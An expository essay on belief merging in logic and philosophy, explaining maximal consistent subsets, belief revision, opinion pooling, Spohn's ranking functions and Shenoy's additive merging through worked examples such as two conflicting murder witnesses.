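# Merging Conflicting Information from Several Sources: Spohn's Ranking Functions and the Merging Operators Built on Them

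## The problem of combining sources that contradict one another

Belief merging is the study of how to form one consistent view of the world from sources that contradict one another, such as witnesses, experts, sensors, or databases. Computer scientists took up the problem in the 1980s and 1990s, when they wanted to combine separately built databases and to put the knowledge of several experts into one program. Philosophers face it when they ask what someone should believe when people tell them conflicting things. One family of answers uses ranking functions, which grade how firmly someone disbelieves each possibility. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced them in *Ordinal Conditional Functions* (1988).

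*Combining Knowledge Bases Consisting of First-Order Theories* (Baral, Kraus and colleagues, 1992) describes a murder case in which two witnesses contradict each other. Someone shoots Don outside a bar at one in the morning, and the two witnesses in the street are both rather drunk. John, who is 85 and stood about 100 yards away, says that the murderer wore an orange coat. He heard a car drive off but was too scared to look at it. Bill, who is 30 and stood about 75 yards away, says that the coat was dark and that the murderer left in a pink Mercedes. The police suspect Don's three close friends, Jeff, Ed and Tom. Jeff has an orange coat, Ed has a black one, and both own a pink Mercedes. Tom cannot drive. The murderer is therefore Jeff if John is right about the coat, and Ed if Bill is right.

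Accepting everything that both men say is appealing because pooling information lets an investigator reach conclusions that no single source could reach. John knows nothing about who owns which coat, and the police did not see the shooting, but together their information points to Jeff. Once the pooled statements contradict each other, however, classical logic is no help, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that the coat was both orange and not orange. Since it was orange, either it was orange or Tom did it. But it was not orange, so Tom did it. The same two steps also prove that Tom is innocent and that Don is alive.

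The opposite method keeps only what every source believes. This is safe but discards far too much. John did not see the car and has no belief about its make, so the method loses Bill's belief that it was a pink Mercedes, even though nobody disputes it. If we add a third witness who slept through the murder and has no beliefs about it, the merged result contains no beliefs about the murder.

Baral, Kraus and Minker (1991) considered some compromises in *Combining Multiple Knowledge Bases*. An oracle could settle each dispute, but someone would have to supply it with the truth. If the sources can be ranked by competence, the more competent one could be trusted, such as an oncologist over a cardiologist on cancer. Marking every disputed fact as unknown is also possible, but it also loses information. If one database lists Nick as Ken's father and another lists George, "unknown" discards the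 fact that the databases narrow the choice to two men.

### Worlds, propositions and belief bases

The problem can be made exact with two statements. Let p stand for "the murderer wore an orange coat" and q for "the murderer drove off in a pink Mercedes". A world is one complete way things could be, so here it fixes p and q as true or false. The four worlds are 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit gives the truth value of p and the second that of q. We write ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". John believes p, and Bill believes ¬p ∧ q, since a dark coat is not orange.

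| World | Orange coat (p) | Pink Mercedes (q) | John's belief, p | Bill's belief, ¬p ∧ q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | true | true | true | false |
| 10 | true | false | true | false |
| 01 | false | true | false | true |
| 00 | false | false | false | false |

A proposition is the set of worlds in which it is true, so p is {11, 10} and q is {11, 01}. A belief base is a formula, or a finite set of formulas, stating what a source believes but not how strongly. The models of a base are the worlds in which every formula in it is true. The source believes that the actual world is one of these models, so it believes every proposition that contains all of them. The only model of Bill's base is 01, which is in {11, 01}, so Bill believes q.

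Accepting everything the two eyewitnesses say means intersecting their sets of models, but {11, 10} and {01} have no world in common. Keeping only what they agree on means taking the union, {11, 10, 01}. This is the proposition p ∨ q (an orange coat, a pink Mercedes, or both), which rules out only one of the four worlds.

Spohn acknowledges that treating beliefs as sets of worlds idealises the believer. Two sentences that are true in the same worlds count as the same belief, so the believer can never overlook that one sentence follows from another. No real person reasons this perfectly, but the idealisation is standard in this field. It matters below because some merging methods violate it.

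### Maximal consistent subsets

The early remedy combines the sentences from all the bases into one set and finds its maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent subsets that would become inconsistent if any other sentence from the set were added. For example, if John contributes p and Bill contributes ¬p and q, the combined set {p, ¬p, q} has two maximal consistent subsets, {p, q} and {¬p, q}.

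Baral and colleagues describe two ways to reason from these subsets. A cautious reasoner accepts only what follows from every subset. Here that is q, which leaves the worlds 11 and 01. This is better than keeping only the shared beliefs, since it keeps the information about the Mercedes, which narrows the suspects to Jeff and Ed when combined with what the police know. A bold reasoner picks one subset, treats it as the truth, and so gets a single name. Nothing in the combined information favours {p, q} over {¬p, q}, so the choice is arbitrary, even though a man's liberty depends on it.

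The number of candidates also grows quickly. If two sources disagree on n independent statements, the combined set has 2ⁿ maximal consistent subsets, so ten disagreements produce 1,024. One refinement keeps only the subsets with the most sentences, on the assumption that experts make few mistakes. This reduces the number of candidates in some cases, but not for Jeff and Ed, whose subsets have two sentences each.

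The result also depends on how testimony is divided into sentences. If a police clerk records Bill's testimony as one sentence, ¬p ∧ q, instead of two, Bill's beliefs are unchanged, but the combined set becomes {p, ¬p ∧ q}. Its maximal consistent subsets are {p} and {¬p ∧ q}, and q does not follow from the first, so the cautious reasoner can no longer conclude that the car was a Mercedes. Baral and colleagues point out this dependence on wording themselves. It has some merit. If Bill saw the coat and the car separately, a mistake about one is no reason to doubt the other, and writing two sentences is a way to record that. But this works only if the division into sentences is meaningful, and in many databases it is an accident of how someone typed the entries.

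The heap has another defect when it combines more than two sources. Gabriella Pigozzi gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation*, an entry she revised in 2025. Four medical experts advise on vaccines A, B, C and D for people over 65. Two of them say that A and B are effective. The third says that D is effective and A is not. The fourth says that A is effective, and that if B is effective then so is C. If a, b, c and d stand for the claims that the respective vaccines are effective, the heap is {a, ¬a, b, b → c, d}. It has two maximal consistent subsets, which differ only in that one contains a and the other ¬a. Three of the four experts say that A is effective, but the method doesn't settle whether it is, because a goes into the heap once no matter how many experts assert it.

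Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, treat this as the difference between merging and mere reasoning with inconsistent information. Their merging operators are rules that work on a profile, a list of the sources' belief bases with repetitions allowed, so they can take account of who said what. They also describe a repair to the older method that keeps only those maximal consistent subsets that are consistent with the largest number of bases. In the vaccine case, the subset with a is consistent with three experts' bases and the subset with ¬a with only one, so the result is that A is effective. The repaired method counts how many sources support each side, but its result still depends on how the bases are worded.

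### Why revision is not enough

Logicians had a theory of belief revision before they had one of merging. Belief revision, as Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson formulated it in 1985, concerns a person who holds some beliefs and receives new information that may contradict them. The theory assumes that the new information takes priority over the old beliefs. For example, suppose someone gathers from a friend that Rob has no children, and then Rob mentions his child. The person accepts that Rob has a child and gives up the belief that he has none, along with whatever depended on it.

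That assumption is reasonable for Rob but not for the two witnesses. If the police hear John first and revise by what Bill tells them, they end up with ¬p ∧ q and arrest Ed. If they hear Bill first, they accept p and arrest Jeff. The order of the interviews should not decide whom they arrest. Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish revision, which combines two pieces of information while giving precedence to one, from merging, which is for cases with no strict precedence. However, merging a single base under a constraint that the result must satisfy revises that base, with the constraint as the new information.

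Baral and colleagues show that merging sources by repeated revision, from the least trusted to the most trusted, can discard a claim unnecessarily, even when everyone agrees on the order of trust. In their example, the least trusted of three experts says that snakes have no wings. The second says that things without wings do not fly, and also that snakes fly. The third, the most trusted, says that snakes do not fly. Combining the first two in favour of the second removes "snakes have no wings", since it contradicts the second expert's two claims taken together. The third expert then overrules "snakes fly". Nothing now contradicts the first expert's claim, but the procedure does not restore it. Working down from the most trusted expert keeps it.

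Merging also differs from update. *Compositional Belief Update* (Delgrande, Jin and Pelletier, 2008) gives the usual distinction, in which revision corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, while update adjusts them because the world has changed. John and Bill describe the same event, and at least one of them is wrong. If they had described the street on different nights, both could have been right, and their reports would not have needed merging.

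### Why not average probabilities?

A statistician might ask each witness for a probability instead of a belief. Combining these probabilities is called opinion pooling, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews three main ways to do it. Suppose John gives an orange coat a probability of 0.9 and Bill gives it 0.2. Linear pooling takes the ordinary average, 0.55. Geometric pooling multiplies the two witnesses' probabilities for each possibility, orange and not orange, takes the square roots, and rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.6. Multiplicative pooling does the same without the square roots, which gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

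Methods that combine a probability from each source into a single probability may well be the right ones where the sources can supply genuine numerical probabilities. However, they do not determine what to believe, and a rule of believing whatever has a high enough probability leads to the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999 of losing. Someone who believes everything with a probability above 0.99 will believe of each ticket that it will lose and, combining these beliefs, that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. The same problem arises for any threshold below 1 if the lottery is large enough. The rule fails because someone who believes several propositions should also believe their conjunction, but the conjunction of highly probable propositions can itself be improbable.

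Spohn concluded that plain belief needs its own theory. He thought the existing one was in "much poorer shape" than probability theory, which has a worked-out account of how opinions should change with evidence and how reasons weigh against each other.

### What a plain set of beliefs leaves out

Let C be the set of worlds that a person's beliefs leave open, and let A be a proposition the person learns. If some worlds in C are also in A, the new set is their overlap, C ∩ A, so the person keeps every old belief and adds the new one. If C and A have no world in common, the person has to give up some old beliefs, and Spohn's diagnosis is that C does not determine which. In general, we can say only that the new set is a non-empty subset of A.

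Bill's belief set C, which is {01}, does not determine what he will believe if part of it proves false. Suppose a security camera proves that the coat was orange, so that A is {11, 10}. His new set could be {11}, in which case he still believes the car was a pink Mercedes. It could also be {10}, in which case he thinks it was some other car, or {11, 10}, in which case he no longer knows. Now imagine two versions of Bill. The first saw the car clearly under a street lamp. The second inferred from the dark coat that the wearer was Ed, and assumed the car was Ed's. Both have the belief base ¬p ∧ q, so any method that uses only belief bases must treat them the same, even though the footage makes the second Bill's testimony about the car worthless and leaves the first Bill's reliable.

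Revision theory uses an entrenchment ordering to decide which beliefs to give up when new information contradicts them. The ordering ranks a person's beliefs by how reluctant she is to give them up, and the least entrenched go first. In *Ranking Theory*, Huber gives the example of Sophia, who believes that it will rain on Tuesday, that Wednesday will be sunny and that weather forecasts are always right. She then learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She has to give up either her belief about Wednesday or her belief about forecasts. The list of her beliefs does not determine which, so she gives up whichever is less entrenched.

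An ordering of this kind has two limits when it comes to merging. It compares Sophia's beliefs only with one another, whereas the police need to know whether John is surer of the orange coat than Bill is of the dark one. It also supports only one revision. The theory takes a belief set with its ordering and returns a new belief set, but it doesn't specify the new ordering, so the person has no guidance the next time something surprises her. Spohn called this problem "obvious and grave" and remarked that it had received surprisingly little attention. Thomas Meyer's *On the semantics of merging* (2000) later applied the lesson to several sources by merging graded orderings of worlds instead of belief bases.

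Ranks are meant to describe a source's state of belief. The description should determine which propositions the source believes and how firmly, and also what it would believe, and how firmly, after learning that some of those propositions are false.

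## Ranking functions: degrees of disbelief and how they change

A ranking function, κ (kappa), gives every world a natural number, its rank, which is the degree to which a person disbelieves that world. Rank 0 means no disbelief, and higher ranks mean firmer disbelief. At least one world must have rank 0, since someone who disbelieved every world would have ruled out every possibility.

Ranks can distinguish the Bill who saw the car clearly from the Bill who inferred it from the coat. Suppose their ranks are as follows.

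| World | Coat | Car | First Bill | Second Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | orange | other | 5 | 2 |
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 0 | 0 |
| 00 | dark | other | 3 | 3 |

### Ranks and beliefs

A proposition has the rank of its lowest-ranked world, so p, the orange coat, has rank 2 for both Bills. It follows that the rank of a disjunction is the lower of its disjuncts' ranks:

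κ(A ∨ B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

In *A General Non-Probabilistic Theory of Inductive Reasoning*, Spohn (1990) argues for this law. A ∨ B is true whenever A or B is true, so nobody should disbelieve it more firmly than she disbelieves either one. If someone could disbelieve it less firmly than both, she might disbelieve A and disbelieve B without disbelieving A ∨ B. Spohn's 1988 paper compares probabilities to territory, where a team's total is the sum of its members' holdings, and ranks to a race, where a team does as well as its best runner.

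A person believes A if she disbelieves ¬A, that is, if κ(¬A) > 0. A rank of 0 for A is not enough, because ¬A can also have rank 0, and then she has no opinion. A and ¬A cannot both have positive ranks, since one of them contains a world with rank 0. The two-sided rank τ(A) = κ(¬A) − κ(A) is positive if she believes A, negative if she disbelieves it and 0 if she has no opinion. For the first Bill, τ is −2 for the orange coat and 3 for the pink Mercedes.

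Four worlds make sixteen propositions, and each Bill believes the eight that contain 01, because their negations contain only worlds with positive ranks. These beliefs are consistent, since all eight are true in 01. They are also closed under logic, since any proposition they entail is true in 01 and is therefore one of the eight. The same argument works for any ranking function, with the set of all rank-0 worlds in place of 01.

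A conjunction is as firm as its least firm conjunct. The first Bill believes in the dark coat with firmness 2 and in the pink Mercedes with firmness 3, so he believes both together with firmness 2. A long conjunction of beliefs is therefore still believed, even if its probability is low, and the lottery paradox cannot arise. In a fair lottery there is a world for each winning ticket and no reason to rank one above another. One of them must have rank 0, so they all do, and the person does not believe that any particular ticket will lose. This is a drawback, because many people would say they do believe their own ticket will lose.

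*A Survey of Ranking Theory* (Spohn 2009) allows any threshold z for belief, not just 0, so that a person believes A only if τ(A) > z. With a threshold of 2, the first Bill still believes in the pink Mercedes but has no opinion about the coat. Beliefs stay consistent and closed under logical consequence at any threshold, which is not true of a threshold for probabilities.

### Conditional ranks

The conditional rank of B given A is the difference between the rank of both together and the rank of A:

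κ(B | A) = κ(A ∧ B) − κ(A)

For the first Bill, the rank of "other car" given an orange coat is 5 − 2 = 3, so he would still believe in the Mercedes if he accepted that the coat was orange. For the second Bill it is 2 − 2 = 0, the same as the rank of "pink Mercedes" given an orange coat, so he would have no opinion about the car. The two men have the same beliefs and differ in the rank of one world, but that difference records where their belief about the car came from. For the first Bill the coat and the car are independent, meaning that the rank of any combination is the sum of the separate ranks, as in 5 = 2 + 3.

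Conditional ranks can also represent rules with exceptions. In Spohn's example, someone knows nothing about an animal called Tweetie. She gives rank 0 to the possibility that Tweetie is a flying bird but not a penguin, 2 to a flightless bird that is not a penguin, 1 to a flightless penguin and 4 to a flying penguin. (Penguins that are not birds get much higher ranks.) Given that Tweetie is a bird, flightlessness has rank 1, so she believes that it flies. Given that it is a penguin, flight has rank 4 − 1 = 3, so she believes that it does not fly, and she can hold both conditional beliefs at once.

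The economist G. L. S. Shackle had earlier proposed degrees of "potential surprise" that obey the same laws for negation and disjunction. But he took the degree of a conjunction to be the larger of the surprise at A and the surprise at B given A, and Spohn objects that Shackle had no workable account of surprise at B given A. For the second Bill, an orange coat has degree 2, and so does an orange coat with another car. Shackle's formula then holds whether the degree of "other car" given an orange coat is 0, 1 or 2, so it does not settle whether Bill would give up the Mercedes, whereas subtraction gives a single answer.

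### The second change of mind

Sophia's story shows why Spohn wanted numbers. She gave up her belief in a sunny Wednesday when she learned that the forecast predicted rain on Tuesday and Wednesday. Huber continues the story to Tuesday, when the sun shines. Either she misheard the forecast, or forecasts are not always right. To decide whether to give up her belief that she heard correctly or her belief that forecasts are always right, she needs to know which is now more entrenched. She cannot find this out from the standard theory, since it supplies no new ordering after the first revision. Peter Gärdenfors and Hans Rott concluded more generally that a theory should represent a person's state in the same form before and after a change. Spohn's *Ranks AGM Style* says that a theory of belief revision without a solution to this problem does not deserve its name.

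In 1988 Spohn considered and rejected two rules for turning an old plausibility ordering into a new one. Suppose Bill's ordering, from most to least plausible, is 01, 11, 00, 10, and he learns that the coat was orange.

One rule moves all the orange-coat worlds to the front, which gives 11, 10, 01, 00. This treats the information as almost beyond doubt. Even if Bill heard it only from a passer-by, the world he found least plausible would now come ahead of what he thinks he saw. The rule also loses the original ordering. Bill would have ended with the same order if he had started with 01, 00, 11, 10, so if the passer-by later admits to making it up, he cannot work out which ordering to return to. The order in which he learns things also matters, even when they do not conflict. Learning of the orange coat and then the pink Mercedes puts 01 in second place, while learning of the Mercedes first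 puts 10 there.

The other rule moves only the best orange-coat world to the front, giving 11, 01, 00, 10. This gives the information about the coat too little weight. If Bill next learns that the car was not a pink Mercedes, the best remaining world is 00, so he goes back to believing the coat was dark, even though the new information was only about the car.

Spohn concluded that any such rule fixes in advance how firmly a person accepts new information. Firmness has to be an input instead, because seeing something usually justifies more confidence than hearing about it. He also concluded that the distances between worlds matter as well as their order, because closing the gaps makes a change irreversible.

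Some researchers continued to work with orderings. Abhaya Nayak later defended a version of the first rule, and Craig Boutilier a version of the second. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed conditions that any rule should meet, for instance that learning A should not change the order among the worlds where A is true. Spohn's rule meets their conditions, but Huber notes that many conflicting rules do too.

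### Spohn's rule for changing ranks

Suppose that an experience leads someone to believe A with firmness m. Spohn's conditionalization gives each world w a new rank κ′(w):

- if A is true in w, κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(A)
- if A is false in w, κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬A) + m

The worlds where A is true shift together in rank until the lowest-ranked has rank 0, and the worlds where A is false shift together until the lowest-ranked has rank m. The differences in rank within each group stay the same because the experience was only about A.

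Suppose the security footage leads both Bills to believe in the orange coat with firmness 4. The orange coat previously had rank 2 and the dark coat had rank 0, so 11 and 10 each go down by 2, while 01 and 00 each go up by 4.

| World | First Bill, before | First Bill, after | Second Bill, before | Second Bill, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
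| 00 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |

The first Bill now believes that the coat was orange and still believes, with firmness 3, that the car was a pink Mercedes. The second Bill has no opinion about the car.

The result is again a ranking function, so the rule applies to the next piece of news. If the first Bill then learns, with firmness 5, that the car was not a pink Mercedes, his new ranks for 11, 10, 01 and 00 are 5, 0, 9 and 4. He still believes with firmness 4 that the coat was orange, whereas the second rejected rule would have made him drop that belief. The change is reversible. If, before he hears anything else about the car, he learns that the footage is from another night, conditionalizing on the dark coat with firmness 2 restores his original ranks exactly.

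Huber assigns numbers to Sophia's beliefs. After hearing the forecast, she believes with firmness 13 that it predicted rain, but with firmness only 6 that forecasts are always right. On Tuesday she sees that it is sunny, which she also believes with firmness 13, and she concludes that forecasts are not always right. She still believes that the forecast predicted rain, and she goes back to expecting sun on Wednesday.

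The rule can weaken a belief as well as strengthen it. If someone believes A with firmness 4, setting m to 6 strengthens the belief, setting it to 1 weakens it, and setting it to 0 leaves her with no opinion about A.

It also extends to experiences that bear on several possibilities at once, much as Richard Jeffrey's rule does for probabilities. In an example from Huber's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (2009), a hotel guest knows that the carpet in her room is beige, brown or black. She opens the door at night and sees only that it is rather dark, so beige goes to rank 1 and the other two stay at 0. Before she looked, dark furniture had conditional rank 0 given a beige carpet and 3 given a brown or black one. The new rank of dark furniture is the lowest of 0 + 1, 3 + 0 and 3 + 0, which is 1. She now weakly believes that the furniture, which she has not seen, is not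 dark.

The rule does not supply m, the firmness a person's belief ends up with. It depends on her earlier beliefs as well as on the evidence, but it is easy to mistake for the strength of the evidence alone. Suppose a second, blurrier camera also shows an orange coat. If Bill sets m to the strength of this recording, say 1, his belief in the orange coat falls from 4 to 1, even though the new evidence supports it. Prakash Shenoy's 1991 version of the rule avoids this problem because its input is how far the evidence shifts the ranks.

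### What the numbers mean: giving up beliefs

Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, raises the objection that his ranks look arbitrary. It is unclear what it means for Bill to disbelieve something to degree 5 and not 4 or 6, or how two rankings differ if they put the worlds in the same order. Spohn says that an appeal to vague feelings about strength of belief would be a poor answer. Economists faced a similar complaint about numerical utility until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences, if they satisfy certain conditions, determine the numbers.

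*The Measurement of Ranks and the Laws of Iterated Contraction* (Hild and Spohn, 2008) proves a comparable result for ranks using contraction, which means giving up a belief without adopting its opposite. Contracting a belief A is conditionalizing on A with m = 0. Contraction needs no number as an input because there is only one way of having no opinion, whereas adopting a new belief requires settling how firmly to hold it. The beliefs a person keeps after a given series of contractions therefore depend only on her initial ranks.

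An example with three people shows how this reveals distances. They share the first Bill's ranks, except that they give world 10 the ranks 4, 5 and 6 respectively. All three put the worlds in the same order. Each first gives up the belief that the coat was dark, which lowers the ranks of 11 and 10 by 2. Each then gives up the belief that the car was a pink Mercedes, which lowers the ranks of 10 and 00 equally until one reaches 0.

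| Rank of 10 at the start | Ranks of 10 and 00 after the first step | Ranks of 10 and 00 after the second step | World still disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 0 and 1 | 00 |
| 5 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | none |
| 6 | 4 and 3 | 1 and 0 | 10 |

The three now have different plain beliefs. The first still rules out a dark coat with another car, the third still rules out an orange coat with another car, and the second rules out nothing. Their answers show whether the distance from 11 to 10 is smaller than, equal to or larger than that from 01 to 00, without anyone having to report a number.

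With enough comparisons of this kind, we can use the standard theory of measurement to assign numbers to all the ranks. These numbers are unique up to multiplication by a positive constant, so they form a ratio scale, like lengths. A 2-metre table is twice as long as a 1-metre table whether we measure in metres or centimetres. The first Bill's ranks of 0, 2, 3 and 5 could likewise be doubled to 0, 4, 6 and 10, as long as the firmness of any new evidence is doubled too.

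The proof needs more propositions than small examples have. If someone distinguishes only three worlds and ranks them 0, 1 and 2, she will have the same beliefs after every series of contractions as someone who ranks them 0, 1 and 5. One contraction can lower both disbelieved worlds, but after that at most one of them still has a positive rank, so there are no longer two distances to compare. Hild and Spohn rule out such cases by assuming, among other things, that every proposition with a finite rank has several mutually exclusive counterparts with the same rank.

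The person's contractions must also follow certain laws. For example, if she disbelieves two things that could not both be true, the order in which she stops disbelieving them must make no difference. Spohn finds the laws convincing but concedes that ranking theory has shaped his intuitions about them. A critic who rejects one of the laws can reject the measurement too.

I think the result answers the charge of arbitrariness for anyone who accepts these assumptions, because two rankings with different proportions lead to different beliefs after some series of contractions. It is less useful as a practical method, because nobody could put a witness through the required series. The result does not fix a unit, so saying that Bill disbelieves something to degree 2 means nothing by itself. Nor does it relate one person's unit to another's, which matters for merging. It also does not determine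 where belief begins, how firmly Bill should accept the footage, or what ranks he should have started with.

### What the numbers mean: small probabilities

We can also read ranks as orders of magnitude of probabilities. If ε is a small number, say 0.01, a world of rank n has a probability of about εⁿ. For the first Bill, world 11 has a probability of about 10⁻⁴, 00 about 10⁻⁶ and 10 about 10⁻¹⁰, while 01 has nearly all the rest.

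The laws of ranks now follow from those of probability. The probability of an orange coat is 10⁻⁴ + 10⁻¹⁰, which has the same order of magnitude as the larger term, so adding probabilities corresponds to taking the minimum of the ranks. The probability of another car given an orange coat is 10⁻¹⁰ divided by 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶, so dividing probabilities corresponds to subtracting ranks. Similarly, multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding ranks.

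With an ordinary small number as ε, the match is only approximate. A hundred worlds of rank 2, each with a probability of 10⁻⁴, have a total probability of 10⁻², which corresponds to rank 1, while the minimum rule gives 2. The match is exact if ε is infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number), because then no finite number of worlds of rank 2 can add up to one of rank 1. Spohn proved that for every ranking function on finitely many propositions and every infinitesimal ε, some probability measure matches the function in this way. The choice of ε is free, like the choice of unit in Hild and Spohn's result, since replacing ε by its square root doubles every rank.

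This explains why so much of probability theory, including Bayes' theorem and the laws of independence, has a counterpart for ranks. It is less convincing as an account of what Bill has in mind, because a witness who is 95 per cent sure of something leaves far more than an infinitesimal chance of being wrong. Spohn did not build his theory on infinitesimals, and he acknowledged that he saw no reasonable way to handle statistical data with ranks. If the police know that 3 per cent of local coats are orange, they need probabilities to use that figure.

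### What the numbers mean: counting sources

Huber proposes a more concrete reading. Someone who disbelieves that Madrid is the capital of Spain stands on a busy square in Madrid, and passers-by tell him, one after another, that it is. If he stops disbelieving it after the nth person, his initial degree of disbelief was n. The passers-by must be independent and only minimally reliable, which means that each one's word counts for something but as little as possible. On this reading, two such witnesses to an orange coat would bring the first Bill from disbelief to no opinion, and a third would make him believe it.

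Real sources are rarely like this. One expert can change a person's mind at once where a dozen sermons have failed. In Huber's example, a parent whose first-born has confessed to finishing the red wine is little affected when the last-born says there is none left. Huber replies that minimally reliable sources are a theoretical unit and that the reliability of any actual source is a multiple of it, so an expert might count as ten of them.

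This supplies the unit that contraction leaves open, but only for one person at a time, because it depends on whether that person considers the sources independent and minimally reliable. The method may also be circular, because finding out whether Bill considers a source minimally reliable requires knowing how much its reports change his beliefs, which is what the method was meant to measure. Huber (2014), in *Belief Revision II*, does not settle whether counting sources defines ranks or only measures them, and compares this to the question of whether betting odds define a person's probabilities.

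Huber also uses the count to argue that people's degrees of disbelief should behave like ranks. He proved that a person's beliefs, including her conditional ones, are consistent and closed under logic, and remain so through any finite series of experiences, if and only if her degrees of disbelief form a ranking function and she changes them by Spohn's rule or its variants. He recommends ranks as a means to having only true beliefs, which requires at least that the beliefs be consistent. The theorem gives someone without that aim no reason to use ranks.

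## Combining sources by adding their ranks

The simplest way to merge two rankings is to add them. Shenoy (1991), in *On Spohn's Rule for Revision of Beliefs*, proposed adding the two sources' ranks for each world and then normalising, which means subtracting the same number from every rank so that the lowest becomes 0:

(κ₁ ⊕ κ₂)(w) = κ₁(w) + κ₂(w) − K

Here κ₁ and κ₂ are the two rankings, and K is the lowest total that any world receives.

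Suppose John believes with firmness 3 that the coat was orange and has no opinion about the car. He then gives rank 0 to both orange-coat worlds and rank 3 to both dark-coat worlds. The table shows his ranks added to those of each version of Bill, the one who saw the car clearly and the one who inferred it from the coat. K is 2 in both cases.

| World | Coat | Car | John | First Bill | John and first Bill | Second Bill | John and second Bill |
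|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | orange | pink Mercedes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | orange | other | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | dark | pink Mercedes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | dark | other | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Either way, the police believe with firmness 1 that the coat was orange, because John is surer of its colour than Bill is. With the first Bill, they also believe in the pink Mercedes, with firmness 3. With the second Bill, they have no opinion about the car, since his only reason for believing in the Mercedes was a coat colour they reject. If John's firmness were 1 instead of 3, the police would believe the coat was dark, and if it were 2, they would have no opinion about the coat. This assumes that a rank of 2 means the same for both men.

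K is 0 exactly when some world has rank 0 for both sources. The merged ranking then gives rank 0 to just those worlds, so merging amounts to accepting everything that either source believes. A positive K means that the sources' beliefs contradict each other. How a clerk divides the testimony into sentences doesn't affect the result, because the rule adds the ranks of worlds.

### The force of the evidence and the resulting belief

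Shenoy presented addition as another form of Spohn's conditionalization and proved the two equivalent. Spohn's rule takes as input the firmness m with which the person ends up believing A, while Shenoy's takes a second ranking that represents the new evidence by itself.

A single subtraction converts one input into the other. If the person's two-sided rank for A was τ(A) before the evidence and is m afterwards, the evidence shifted it by m − τ(A). When this number is positive, the evidence ranking gives A rank 0 and ¬A rank m − τ(A). When it is negative, the evidence counted against A, so A gets rank τ(A) − m and ¬A gets 0. Adding this ranking has the same effect as Spohn's rule because both shift all the worlds where A is true by one amount and all those where A is false by another.

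The first Bill's two-sided rank for an orange coat was −2, and the security footage raised it to 4. The footage therefore had a force of 6, so it can be represented by a ranking that gives orange-coat worlds 0 and dark-coat worlds 6. Adding this to Bill's ranks of 2, 5, 0 and 3 gives 2, 5, 6 and 9, which normalise to 0, 3, 4 and 7, the same ranks that Spohn's rule gave. The second camera is blurrier and has a force of 1, so it adds 1 to the dark-coat worlds, and Bill's belief in the orange coat rises from 4 to 5 instead of falling to 1.

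The equivalence also holds when the evidence bears on many possibilities at once. Every change by the general form of Spohn's rule is the addition of some ranking, and every addition is such a change. (Spohn himself suggested how to state this theorem.)

Spohn later called his own version result-oriented and Shenoy's evidence-oriented. He gives six ways of learning that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle, from reading a sensationalist newspaper story to travelling there and seeing them. Each has a different force, but two readers of the same story can end up with different values of m. Huber notes that probability theory has the same two kinds of rule. Jeffrey's rule takes the resulting probabilities as its input, and a rule that Hartry Field proposed in 1978 takes the force of the evidence.

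For merging, the evidence-oriented version is the natural one, because the police want to know how much John's testimony should count by itself.

### Why revision depends on order and combination does not

Shenoy illustrates the point with an example set on a winter morning. At 5.55 someone is lying in bed with the curtains drawn and has no opinion about whether it is snowing. At six a radio announcer says that it is snowing in the city, and she comes to believe this with firmness 1. At 6.05 she opens the curtains and sees the wind blowing snow around on the ground, but none seems to be falling. It is still dark, so she can't be certain, and she ends up believing with firmness 1 that it is not snowing.

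Spohn's rule receives two inputs here, firmness 1 for snow and then firmness 1 for no snow. If the order were reversed, she would end up believing that it is snowing. Shenoy does not consider this a defect, because the reversed calculation does not correspond to anything in the story. The second input describes what she believed at 6.05, after hearing the radio, not what the view alone would have led her to believe.

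The force of the view is how much it changed her ranks when she opened the curtains. Snow went from 0 to 1 and no snow went from 1 to 0, so the view raised snow's rank by 2 relative to no snow. It was therefore twice as strong as the radio report, even though the two firmnesses were equal. If she adds the evidence instead, she ends up with the same ranks in either order.

| | Radio's evidence | Window's evidence | After the radio only | After the window only | After both, in either order |
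|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| No snow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spohn's rule can also give the same result whichever piece of evidence comes first. In another of Shenoy's examples, a detective with three suspects, x, y and z, starts with no opinion about which one is guilty. Suspect x has a weak alibi, so the detective comes to disbelieve with firmness 1 that x is guilty. Suspect y has a better alibi, so the detective disbelieves with firmness 2 that y is guilty. The final ranks of x, y and z are 1, 2 and 0 whichever interview comes first, because hearing one suspect's alibi does not change how firmly the detective disbelieves that the other is guilty.

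Adding ranks avoids the problem of order only if each piece of evidence has the same force whenever it arrives. Suppose the radio report had made the woman more inclined to see the blowing snow as falling snow. What she saw would then have been weaker evidence after the report than before it, and no single ranking could represent it in both orders.

### Other properties of the rule

Adding ranks is commutative and associative, so any number of sources can be combined in any order and grouping with the same result. A source with no opinions gives every world rank 0 and changes nothing. The witness who slept through the murder therefore has no effect here, although the same witness left the police with no beliefs when they kept only what all the sources agreed on.

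Adding a ranking to itself doubles every rank. The first Bill's ranks of 2, 5, 0 and 3 become 4, 10, 0 and 6, so the beliefs stay the same but are twice as firm. This is reasonable if two people saw the same thing independently. It also means that a view will prevail over any fixed opposition if enough sources repeat it.

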